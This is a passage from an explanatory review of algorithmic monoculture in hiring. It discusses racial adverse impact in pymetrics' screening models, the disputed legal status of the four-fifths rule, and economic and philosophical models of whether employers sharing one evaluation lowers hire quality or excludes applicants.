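That left employers' reactions to names and group signals as almost the only possible source of correlation, and the average reactions were small. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. If every employer had shared exactly that preference, the chance of both of two employers rejecting an applicant would have risen by only about 0.01 percentage points. This design would therefore probably produce nearly independent rejections even if recruiters everywhere agreed closely about real applicants.

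The samples also differ in other ways. pymetrics recommended more than half of its applicants, for positions in many countries that ranged from entry level to director. The fictitious applicants sought entry-level jobs in the United States, and a callback could depend on software, a recruiter or both. A fairer test would have recruiters at several companies judge the same real applicants on the same information that the models had. Without such a test, the pymetrics data show that one vendor's decisions were strongly correlated, but they don't show how much less often applicants would have been rejected everywhere if their employers had screened separately. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that the paper contains no causal evidence.

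### Racial gaps that pooling hides

The usual American test for unequal hiring results is the four-fifths rule. An auditor divides the share of a group that passes a selection stage by the share in the group that passes most often. The result is the impact ratio, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts the group at a substantial disadvantage. Bommasani and colleagues also required the difference to be statistically significant. They calculated

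*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' pass rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *p* the pass rate of both groups together. A value of at least 1.96 in either direction counts as significant.

Suppose a model recommends 60% of 400 White applicants and 45% of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75 and *z* is 2.7, so the position shows adverse impact. If only 40 Black people had applied and the rates were the same, *z* would be 1.8 and the position would pass. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so the researchers applied a correction that limits their expected share of the flagged positions to 5%.

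They tested only positions with enough applicants who had stated their race. The results by position looked quite different from those for all applications together:

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.32%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.62%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.80%) |
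| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.46%) |

In the pooled data, every group comfortably passes the adverse impact test, which matches pymetrics' earlier published results. But 25.87% of applications from Black people and 14.74% of those from Asian people went to positions that showed adverse impact on the applicant's group. If those positions had recommended everyone at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed. Without the correction for false alarms, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6% of positions.

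Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates the effect of pooling results across jobs with the example of a vendor that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but seldom for finance jobs. If the warehouse model passes 60% of Black and 45% of White applicants, the finance model does the reverse, and each group applies in equal numbers to both jobs, the pooled pass rates are identical. In the pymetrics data, dilution probably hid more adverse impact than this kind of cancelling out. Only four positions showed adverse impact on White applicants, but 690 of the 772 positions tested for adverse impact on Black applicants showed none, and their results outweighed those of the other 82. Fairer results elsewhere don't help an applicant for one of those 82 positions, so the researchers recommend that auditors test each position separately.

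pymetrics did test its models for adverse impact before using them. It applied each new model to a panel of usually more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group, and its policy was to discard any model whose impact ratio fell below 0.8. Wilson and colleagues tried to get a biased model past these checks by tampering with the training data and failed. But the people who apply for a particular job may differ from the panel, so a model with a ratio of 0.85 in the test could fall below 0.8 in use. The audit covered the checks before release and not the results among real applicants, so its favourable findings do not contradict the later ones. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

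The company's tests also treated race and sex separately. When Bommasani and colleagues combined them, 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase over the separate tests may come from the method, because comparing each group with the most successful of many small groups makes the test harder to pass. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the researchers expect that they have undercounted the applicants and positions affected, though complete data could move the percentages in either direction.

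The cause of the racial gaps is unknown. Bana told Smith she guesses that some behaviour in the games stands in for race. For example, a person who has known poverty may take fewer risks with the balloons. The models also learned from each client's current employees, who may not have been diverse. Neither explanation would settle whether a model was unlawful. Under the traditional legal test, an employer can defend a method with adverse impact by showing that it is related to the job. The researchers also could not tell whether an equally useful model with smaller gaps was available.

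Kline and colleagues measured a different kind of discrimination, in which employers treat equally qualified applicants differently because of their names. They estimate that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of the jobs in their experiment. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The racial gaps varied little with the outside software companies used to run their hiring websites, so screening algorithms probably do not explain why some companies discriminated more than others. Overall, Black applicants were about 92% as likely as White applicants to hear from an employer, which would pass the four-fifths rule. Passing the rule therefore does not rule out discrimination by name, and some pymetrics models failed it without using names.

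The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, and other federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines are based on an unconstitutional reading of that law. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that many years of Supreme Court decisions support enforcing the law's ban on practices with unequal effects. On 31 July the government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules, which NT Lakis expects to have limited practical effect on private employers. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for its review, according to Law360's *EEOC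 Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda, which National Law Review summarises, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

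## The quality of hires when employers share an evaluation

The pymetrics records do not include job performance, so they cannot show whether employers that share a screen hire worse workers. Researchers have mostly studied this question with mathematical models. In these models, every evaluation contains errors, and employers that share an evaluation also share its errors. Match quality then depends on how accurate each evaluation is and how much evaluations differ between employers.

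### Two firms and a more accurate ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) began this research in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm can observe that value. Each firm uses either a private ranking, such as its own recruiter's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order. The first hires the top candidate on its list, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list. Candidates accept any offer.

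Suppose that there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. A ranking can put some pairs of them in the wrong order. In the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each ranking has a weight of *q*^*d*, where *d* is the number of inverted pairs and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. Of the six possible rankings, one has no inverted pairs, two have one, two have two and one has three, so the probability of a given ranking is

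*q*^*d* / (1 + 2*q* + 2*q*² + *q*³).

A smaller *q* means a more accurate ranking. Let *q* be 0.50 for the private rankings and 0.46 for the shared one. A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the shared ranking 59.8%. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over the cases where the firm hires first and where it hires second.

| | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
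|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm does better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each expects a hire worth 1.236, which is less than the 1.241 each would expect if both kept their private rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower. The two firms together do best when only one uses the algorithm, with an average hire worth 1.253.

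When both firms switch to the shared ranking, its accuracy raises the expected value of the hire made by the firm that goes first from 1.429 to 1.472. The expected value of the second firm's hire falls by more, from 1.054 to 1.000, because that firm has to take the runner-up on a list its rival has already used. A ranking of its own would help the second firm most when the first has mistakenly hired the middle candidate. In that case, the shared list has already underrated the best candidate, and it places that person above the weakest only 68% of the time, compared with 76% for a fresh private ranking.

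A firm that adopts the algorithm also hires the best candidate more often, which leaves its rival with weaker people to choose from. The firm has no reason to consider this harm to its rival when deciding whether to adopt the algorithm.

### The size of the loss

The loss in this example is less than 0.5%, and it arises only if the algorithm is slightly better than the private rankings, putting the best candidate first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm is less accurate than that, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own ranking. If it is more accurate, both firms hire better people by sharing it. Within this range, the loss never exceeds about 0.8%.

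The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are similar in size. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth about 0.551 when all the firms share an evaluation and 0.552 when none does. In another example, with two firms and three candidates, the loss is about 4%. That figure looks larger partly because the candidates' values centre on zero, so a random hire is worth nothing on average. As a share of the gain over random hiring, the loss in the worked example is 2.3%. The loss could matter more if a bad hire costs more in wages than they produce. Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases in which the firms would make a net gain under the best arrangement but a net loss when both share.

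They prove that the paradox can occur under quite general conditions. In the Mallows model, for any accuracy of the private rankings and any candidate values, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose even though this leaves them jointly worse off. They prove the same for rankings based on each candidate's value plus a random error from a normal or Laplace distribution, but only with three candidates. With 15 candidates and Laplace errors, the firm that hires second can do better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. With Gumbel errors, independence makes no difference. Even in this simple model, then, whether sharing lowers match quality depends on the kind of errors the evaluators make.

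### Many employers and one cutoff

The effect can be much larger with many employers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many applicants and several firms, each with the same number of jobs. Applicants outnumber jobs, and each applicant ranks the firms in random order. An applicant with true value *v* gets a score of *v* + *X* from a firm, where *X* is a random error. Under monoculture every firm sees the same score for an applicant, and under polyculture each firm's error is independent.

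Peng and Garg assume that the market reaches a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. In such a matching, every firm in their model makes an offer to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoff is the same for every firm because the firms are alike. The model leaves out limits on interviews, which Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) study in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*.

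Under monoculture, an applicant gets a job if the one shared score is above the cutoff. Under polyculture, a single high score is enough, so an applicant gets a job if

*v* + max(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₘ) > *P*,

where *m* is the number of firms and *P* is the cutoff. Since the number of jobs is fixed and applicants have more chances to score well, the cutoff has to be higher under polyculture.

Peng and Garg simulated a market with 1,000 applicants and 500 openings at 25 firms. When the firms shared an evaluation, they hired strong and weak applicants alike, though more of the strong. When they evaluated separately, they hired almost nobody but the strong. In several of their simulations, true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and errors evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. For a very large market with these settings, the formulas give each applicant's chance of a job:

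| Applicant's true value | One shared evaluation | 25 separate evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 90% | nearly 100% |

Hired workers have an average value of 0.667 under the shared evaluation and 0.749 under the separate ones. Perfect selection would give 0.75. The separate evaluations come close to that even though no single firm judges applicants well and the firms exchange no information.

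This happens because at least one firm overrates almost every applicant. The largest of an applicant's 25 errors averages 0.46, with a standard deviation of only 0.04, so nearly all applicants have a best score about 0.46 above their true value. Since this adds about the same amount to everyone's best score, the applicants with the highest true values still rank highest. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, separate evaluation approaches perfect selection whenever the errors are light-tailed, which roughly means that very large errors are rarer than under an exponential distribution. Under a shared evaluation, adding firms does not improve selection.

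The advantage of separate evaluations grows quickly with the number of firms. Two separate evaluations raise the average value from 0.667 to 0.696, and five raise it to 0.730. A shared algorithm can compensate by being more accurate, but in a large market it has to be much more accurate. In this example, its errors would have to be a fifth smaller than those of separate firms to match two of them, and about one-eighth the size to match 25.

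### When some errors are very large

Relying on each applicant's best score works badly if evaluators sometimes make enormous mistakes. Suppose an evaluation overrates an applicant by more than *x* points with probability 1/*x*, for any *x* of at least 1. With one shared evaluation and a cutoff of 2, an applicant worth 0 passes half the time and an applicant worth 1 always passes. With 25 separate evaluations, the cutoff must rise to about 36.6 to keep the weaker applicant's chance at 50%. The stronger applicant's chance is then only 51%, because either applicant now needs some firm to overrate them by more than 35 points.

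Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove the general result. When errors are heavy-tailed in this way, a large market with separate evaluations chooses people at random, so a shared evaluation would select better. Exponential errors lie between the two cases, and in a simulation with 2,000 students and 1,000 college places, the number of colleges made little difference to who got in.

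Hiring software that scores people from 1 to 10 limits the size of any error, so separate evaluation should work well if there are enough employers, though the number needed may be unrealistic. If each employer has a 1% chance of mistakenly giving a weak applicant top marks, one who applies to 25 employers has a 22% chance of getting top marks from at least one of them.

In the published version of *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg also tested the theory on data with real prediction errors. They took census records from Texas and counted people with incomes above a threshold as good applicants. They trained 45 simple models, each using a different two of ten facts about a person, and kept the 20 most accurate. From these they drew 50 sets of five models with similar accuracy, and simulated five firms with 1,000 places each. In 47 of the 50 sets, the firms chose more good applicants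 when each used a different model than when they all shared any one of the five.

In Californian data, this happened in only 19 of the 50 sets, although separate models beat the average of the five shared models in 44. Peng and Garg suggest that the errors there may not have been light-tailed. The test also favours separate evaluation because each model used only two facts, so five firms with different models had more information between them than five firms with the same one. Employers using different language models would gain less from separate evaluation if every model were given the same CV.

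### First choices and extra applications

Sharing an evaluation benefits the applicants who succeed. In Peng and Garg's model, anyone whose shared score is above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who finds work gets their first choice. With 25 separate evaluations and the settings in the table, only about 29% of those who find work get their first choice.

Strong applicants therefore face a trade-off. Under separate evaluation, someone with a true value of 0.9 is almost certain to find a job but has only a 44% chance of getting their first choice. Under a shared evaluation, the same person has a 90% chance of getting their first choice and a 10% chance of getting no job. Which is better depends on how much they fear unemployment. An applicant with a true value of 0.4 is better off under the shared evaluation, because they can get a job only under that system.

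Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that people with several offers may be able to bargain for higher pay. They note that most economic research on this concerns people who already have a job, so it is unclear how much an unemployed applicant would gain.

Most real markets lie between full sharing and full independence. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025) study such markets in *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets*, using colleges and students. As the correlation between colleges' rankings rises, admission cutoffs fall and more students get their first choice. They prove this for two colleges, and for more if the colleges are alike. They also let the correlation differ between social groups. If it rises for only one group, more students in every group get their first choice, but more members of that group get no place anywhere. This can happen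 even if every college's ranking treats the groups equally, so auditing colleges one at a time would not detect it.

In Peng and Garg's model, a second application under a shared evaluation doesn't improve a person's chance of finding work, because it produces the same score. Under separate evaluations, each application is another chance. If applicants to the 25 firms are equally likely to send any number of applications from 1 to 25, then under separate evaluations those who send one have about a 19% chance of a job and those who send 25 have about a 57% chance. Under the shared evaluation, both groups have a 50% chance.

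Under separate evaluation, the quality of hires also falls when some people apply to more firms than others, because some weaker people who apply everywhere take jobs from stronger people who apply to few firms. With the same settings, the average value of those who find work drops from 0.749 to 0.731, still well above the 0.667 under shared evaluation. The advantage of applying to more firms may also be unfair. Peng and Garg cite American college admissions figures showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

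In the simulated market of Kim and colleagues, extra applications helped somewhat when all employers used one language model, roughly doubling the chance of getting a job. This is likely because each employer had only one vacancy, so an applicant could lose a popular job to someone with a higher score and still be the highest-scoring applicant for a less popular one. Peng and Garg's theoretical market has too many applicants for such chance differences between jobs to matter, so every firm is equally hard to get into.

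### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

Peng and Garg's strongest result depends on firms making independent errors. Hedden and Raghavan object that neither people nor algorithms err independently. They cite research in which hiring managers tended to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Algorithms often learn from overlapping data and use the same CVs and LinkedIn profiles.

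The model can also split each firm's error into a part common to all firms and a part specific to that firm. If the correlation between two firms' errors is *ρ*, the common part accounts for a fraction *ρ* of the variance. With many firms and normally distributed errors, taking an applicant's best score removes the effect of the separate parts, as before, but not that of the common part. Even an unlimited number of firms then selects no better than one shared evaluation whose errors are √*ρ* times as large as each firm's.

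Kim and colleagues estimated that the errors of typical language models from different companies have a correlation (*ρ*) of about 0.65, which makes √*ρ* about 0.81. A shared algorithm would therefore select at least as well as the competing models used separately if its errors were a fifth smaller than theirs. The estimate is probably too high. If the true correlation were 0.3, the shared algorithm's errors would have to be 45% smaller.

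Accuracy can matter more than variety when the available models are already similar. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues' simulated market, where employers did best with suppliers' latest models. Among the arrangements that used language models, they did worst when they all shared a single model. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on the researchers' ratings of 30 applicants for 15 jobs.

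### Employers that look for other information

In Peng and Garg's comparison, firms cannot choose whether to share an evaluation. Hedden and Raghavan argue that real employers can, and that an employer whose competitors all use the same algorithm can profit by finding good people whom the algorithm misses. In the two-firm example, a firm with a private ranking as accurate as the shared one would raise the expected value of its hire from 1.236 to 1.264 by using the private ranking while its rival used the shared one. With the less accurate private ranking, the expected value would be only 1.229. An employer therefore has an incentive to be different only if it has an alternative that is nearly as accurate as the shared evaluation.

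*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a similar incentive for AI agents that screen applicants for two firms.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an example in which two agents make the same errors if they read the same information about an applicant, and independent errors if they read different information. Each firm does better if its agent focuses on something the other firm's agent does not.

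*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) calculates how bad the outcome can get when firms choose freely. In an equilibrium, no firm would gain by changing its choice alone. The price of anarchy is the total value of hires under the best combination of choices, divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium. This ratio is 1.014 in the two-firm example, and the paper proves that it is never more than 2, for any number of firms and any number of shared and private rankings.

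The proof compares an equilibrium with the best combination of choices. In the equilibrium, firms that hire earlier may already have taken some of the people whom each firm would hire under the best combination. If the people already taken account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium is worth at least half of that total. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and firms could expect to get at least that much by switching, one at a time, to the rankings they would use under the best combination. Since no firm wants to switch, the equilibrium must already be worth at least as much.

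The bound of 2 cannot be improved. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a market in which only two of a very large number of candidates are worth anything, and both are worth nearly the same. One shared ranking always puts the better of the two first but orders everyone else at random. Another always places both near the top, so the firms would hire both if they all used it. But each firm prefers the first ranking for the chance to hire the best candidate, and together they almost always miss the other one.

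Hedden and Raghavan take the theorem to mean that sharing can do only modest harm when firms choose rationally. But a ratio of 2 means losing half the value of all hires, which few employers would call modest. The theorem rules out disastrous losses, but the reason to expect small ones is that the worked examples produce them. The ratio also measures hiring against the best use of the available rankings, so it can be close to 1 even when all of those rankings are poor.

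The proof also relies on assumptions that may fail in hiring. No candidate can have a negative value, which excludes hires who cost more than they produce. Different rankings must make independent errors, which competing language models do not. Each ranking must also be what Kleinberg and colleagues call stochastically consistent, meaning that, given the positions of all the other candidates, it is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A ranking that systematically places older applicants below less able younger ones would violate this. If the right order is at least 1 − *δ* times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes 1 + 1/(1 − *δ*)², or about 2.6 when *δ* is 0.2. With no limit on such bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms, though Kleinberg and colleagues describe their example of this as unrealistic.

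Employers would also need to know whether they share an evaluation with their competitors. Many cannot tell which foundation model their vendor uses or how many competitors rely on it, so they may not notice that a different source of information would be worth using.

### One algorithm built from many

Hedden and Raghavan's other reply is that a shared algorithm can contain all the information that separate evaluations would have used. In Peng and Garg's model, an algorithm could give each applicant the highest score the separate firms would have given. It would then select the same people as separate evaluations would, and each person selected would get their first choice of firm because every firm would see the same score.

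Averaging the scores is usually better still, because the highest score reflects only an applicant's luckiest evaluation. If 25 firms make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Evaluation errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. In the other, each firm had ten jobs, and candidates were assigned to firms by a stable matching. They compared a single shared evaluation, separate evaluations, and a shared ensemble, which averages the separate evaluations into one score. They scored each system from 0 (firms hired the worst candidates) to 1 (firms hired the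 best).

The ensemble produced the best hires for every number of firms tested. Separate evaluation was a close second, and the ordinary shared evaluation was further behind. The quality of hires therefore fell because one evaluation contains less information than many, not because all firms used the same ranking. The comparison favors the ensemble, which has as many independent evaluations of each candidate as there are firms, while the ordinary shared algorithm has only one.

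Those evaluations would cost money. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of one employer that uses a personality test and another that looks at social media. Adding the second source may not improve the evaluation enough to justify the cost of collecting both for every applicant. An ensemble of hiring managers would be harder still, because each manager would have to assess every candidate. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. Language models can read the same CV several times at little cost, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.65, averaging three models' evaluations would reduce the errors by only about 12%.

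## Whether shared screening leaves more people without jobs

A poor screen can give jobs to the wrong people without changing how many people get one. The most prominent objection to algorithmic monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it also shuts people out of work altogether. The argument has four steps:

1. Many employers use the same screen.
2. That screen rejects the same people at every employer.
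3. Those people therefore remain without work.
4. Sharing a screen therefore leaves more people without work than separate screens would.

Employers do share screens, and pymetrics' models rejected the same people more often than independent decisions would have. But nobody in the pymetrics simulation failed every model, so rejection by "every employer" can only mean rejection by every employer to which a person applied. It is much less certain that people rejected everywhere they applied stay out of work. Bommasani and colleagues write only that monoculture may exclude some applicants from the labour market.

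### Fixed pass marks and fixed numbers of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan deny that repeated rejection means more people without work. Even if all employers use the same ranking, the runner-up at one employer is the best candidate left for the next. If employers fill every job, the number of people without one depends only on how many applicants and jobs there are, as in the earlier example of four employers with ten openings each. The same is true in the market that Peng and Garg model.

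Hedden and Raghavan's smallest example has three candidates and two employers with one job each. If every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate has a one in three chance of ending up without a job, whether the employers share a ranking (two of the six possible rankings) or rank candidates separately (12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings).

The intuition that shared screening leaves more people without jobs comes from imagining that employers hire everyone who reaches a fixed score. Suppose that 100 people apply to the same two employers and 30 of them reach the pass mark at each. If the employers share a screen, the same 30 people pass at both. If the screens are independent, 9 people pass at both, 21 pass only at the first and 21 pass only at the second, so 51 people pass somewhere. The table shows how many of the 100 are left without a job under three hiring rules.

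| What each employer does | Shared screen | Independent screens |
|---|---|---|
| Hires everyone who passes | 70 | 49 |
| Fills exactly 15 jobs with the best scorers it can get | 70 | 70 |
| Fills up to 20 jobs, but only with people who pass | 70 | 60 |

Under the first rule, independent screens leave fewer people out because the employers hire 51 people instead of 30. Hedden and Raghavan object that this comparison assumes more jobs when screens are independent. If each employer has exactly 15 jobs, those with independent screens have to raise their pass marks until only about 16 applicants pass each screen, and the advantage disappears.

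If each employer has 20 jobs and will not hire anyone below the pass mark, ten of the 40 jobs stay empty under the shared screen because it passes only 30 people. Independent screens pass enough people to fill all 40. The fixed-positions reply therefore fails when a shared screen passes fewer people than there are jobs and employers would rather leave a job open than hire someone it rejected. This was probably rare among pymetrics' clients, which usually had far more recommended applicants than jobs. It is more likely in occupations with few applicants. Jobs can also go unfilled because employers all pursue the same candidates, which Hedden and Raghavan accept as a small caveat.

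### Jobs not created and people who stop looking

Peng and Garg note that the quality of matches between workers and jobs could also affect how many positions firms offer later, but they leave this out of their model.

Worse selection can raise employment as well as lower it. Suppose that, in the market Peng and Garg simulate, where applicants' true values run from 0 to 1, employers keep adding jobs as long as they expect the next hire to be worth more than the job costs. If a job costs 0.7, employers that select almost perfectly hire about 30% of applicants, while employers that rely on one shared evaluation hire only 18% because they can be confident about fewer people. If a job costs 0.3, the shared evaluation leads to more hiring, 82% compared with 70%, because employers fail to spot many of the applicants who are worth less than the job costs. In this example, sharing reduces employment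 in jobs that few applicants can do well and increases it in jobs that most can.

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that repeated rejection may lead some people to give up looking for work. If employers still fill every job, this doesn't change how many people are without one, but it changes how official statistics count them. With 100 people and 90 jobs, ten people are out of work. If a different ten miss out each year and keep looking, the unemployment rate is 10%. If the same ten miss out every year and give up, statisticians stop counting them as unemployed, and the rate falls to zero. Hedden and Raghavan expect unemployment rates to differ little between monoculture and polyculture. They may be right, but comparing those rates could miss the people the objection is about. Total employment would fall only if employers later had jobs that those people would have filled.

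### Bias against a whole group

Even if sharing does not change how many people miss out, it can change who does. Critics fear that a shared algorithm could exclude an entire social group. Suppose 100 candidates compete for jobs at 90 firms that each hire one person. A single biased algorithm could rank all ten members of a group last and leave them without jobs, whereas 90 separate algorithms are very unlikely to do so.

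Hedden and Raghavan reply that when firms rank applicants separately, people can go without a job even if no firm ranks them last. If all 90 firms rank someone second and each has a different first choice, that person gets no job. The risk that a whole group is excluded therefore depends on the algorithms. If all rankings are random, shared and separate rankings carry the same risk, about one in 17 trillion for any particular group of ten. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a group, while separate ones may not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan do not think any of these cases is obviously the most realistic.

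However, complete exclusion is a poor test because bias usually lowers a group's chances without eliminating them. If separate models are biased against different groups, the effects partly cancel out across employers, and a shared model removes that protection. The pymetrics models offered little of this protection because their adverse impact fell far more often on Black applicants than on White ones. Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in a shared ranking, because discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm produces every outcome.

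### Rankings that agree more about one group

A group can also lose out because employers' rankings agree more about its members than about other people, even if each ranking is fair on its own. Castera and colleagues call this difference in agreement differential correlation. In Chile, for example, schools give priority to applicants who have a sibling there. In 2023, 21.3% of economically disadvantaged students had this priority, compared with 15.6% of others. Sibling priority raises a child's position at one school only, so it makes schools' rankings of disadvantaged children less alike. A shared hiring algorithm could also create differential correlation if its data were more informative about some groups than others.

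Cutoffs work as in Peng and Garg's model, but Castera and colleagues use a mathematical function, a copula, to control how closely an applicant's scores at different employers agree. They can therefore increase agreement for one group without changing the distribution of its scores at any employer. When employers agree more about a group, the places it loses go to members of all the other groups.

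A simple case shows why. Groups A and B are the same size, and two similar employers have enough jobs for half of all applicants. Half of each group prefers each employer, and both groups' scores have the same distribution. Members of A get independent scores from the two employers, while members of B get the same score from both. If a share *q* of applicants falls below the cutoff at each employer, a member of A fails at both with probability *q*², and a member of B with probability *q*. Since half of all applicants must miss out,

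(*q*² + *q*)/2 = 1/2,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.618. The table compares this with the cases in which employers treat both groups' scores alike.

| Scores from the two employers | Each group's pass rate at each employer | Group A without a job | Group B without a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for both groups | 29.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Independent for A, identical for B | 38.2% | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| Identical for both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

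In the middle row, each employer passes 38.2% of both groups, so a test of pass rates at either employer would give a perfect impact ratio of 1. But 61.8% of group A find work, compared with 38.2% of group B, a ratio of 0.62. The two groups get the same number of offers, but everyone in group B who gets one offer also gets the other. An auditor could find this gap by counting the people each employer hired from each group, because members of B turn down more of their offers.

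The gap is smaller in less extreme cases. If 30% of group A and 50% of group B get a single decision shared by both employers, and everyone else gets independent decisions, 47.7% of A and 52.3% of B end up without a job. The gap widens with more employers. If ten employers offer the same total number of jobs, 43.8% of A and 56.2% of B end up without one.

Differential correlation can also widen or narrow other inequalities. If a group gets higher scores on average, low correlation increases its advantage, while high correlation can cancel or even reverse it. These results depend on cutoffs falling as correlation rises. In simulations with three colleges, a cutoff rose at some point in 38 of 324 combinations of settings, but only by a tiny amount. A bigger uncertainty is whether hiring software's scores are more correlated for some groups than for others, which Castera and colleagues did not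 measure. A vendor with records like those of pymetrics could find out by comparing systemic rejection with the independence baseline separately for each group.

### Arbitrary rejection at scale

Even if sharing leaves no more people without work, it may treat some people unfairly. Hedden and Raghavan reply to critics including Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who also worked on the pymetrics study, and the law professor Deborah Hellman. Creel and Hellman do not object to arbitrary decisions as such. In their view, a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces follows a silly rule but wrongs nobody, because employers do not owe it to applicants to pursue the employer's interests efficiently. A rule can still be wrong for other reasons, for example if it discriminates by race or breaks a promise about how the employer will choose.

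Creel and Hellman argue that losing access to most jobs in a field does far more harm than losing one job, and that harm on that scale needs a justification. Suppose that the few graduates of one college in a model's training data happened to be bad employees, and the model learned to reject everyone from that college. A single employer using the model would miss some good applicants, but if most employers used it, the college's graduates would lose many of their opportunities for a reason that helps nobody. An accurate screen at least benefits employers, but they doubt that this is always enough to justify excluding people so widely. In the abstract of a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel adds that human mistakes typically vary, whereas someone who faces the same model repeatedly may suffer the same mistake each time.

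The fixed-positions reply weakens this argument but does not defeat it. Separate screens would also leave someone without a job, perhaps through bad luck, so the harm of unemployment is not enough on its own. But Creel and Hellman also care about why a person misses out and how many of their opportunities one mistake affects. Data on job performance could show whether that college's graduates are worse employees, but not how strong a justification employers owe to the people they reject.

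### Whether human consideration matters without a job

Hedden and Raghavan also discuss an unpublished manuscript in which Creel bases her objection on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected. She argues that people whom a shared screen turns down everywhere could reasonably reject that system if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to other people. By exclusion she means that no human considers a person's application. Her preferred alternative is for individual employers to add randomness to their screening.

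The reply that the number of positions is fixed does not apply to exclusion in this sense, because recruiters can consider more people without creating any jobs. In the example with two employers and 100 applicants, each employer's screen passes 30 applications, so recruiters read 60 in total. Those 60 applications come from 30 people if the employers share a screen, and from 51 people if their screens are independent.

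Hedden and Raghavan doubt that getting more people past a screen is much of an improvement if the same people get the jobs. They accept that passing a screen can give someone confidence or interview practice, and that human consideration might be valuable in itself. But they think such consideration does little for a person who gets no interview, never learns that anyone read the application and ends up without a job. They also reject Creel's view that people who fail the screen had no chance. A sports team that misses the play-offs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began, and in the same way an applicant has a chance of getting the job while preparing the application.

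This dispute is partly about facts. If recruiters sometimes hire people whom other employers' software marked down, wider human consideration will change who gets jobs. Hedden and Raghavan study a market in which algorithms make the whole hiring decision. They regard this as the most extreme form of monoculture and expect milder forms to be less harmful. But their market has no recruiters who might correct an algorithm's mistakes, so it cannot show how much difference such corrections would make. If human consideration never changed who got a job, the dispute would be only about values, namely whether people are owed that consideration anyway.

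### Fair chances for unequal applicants

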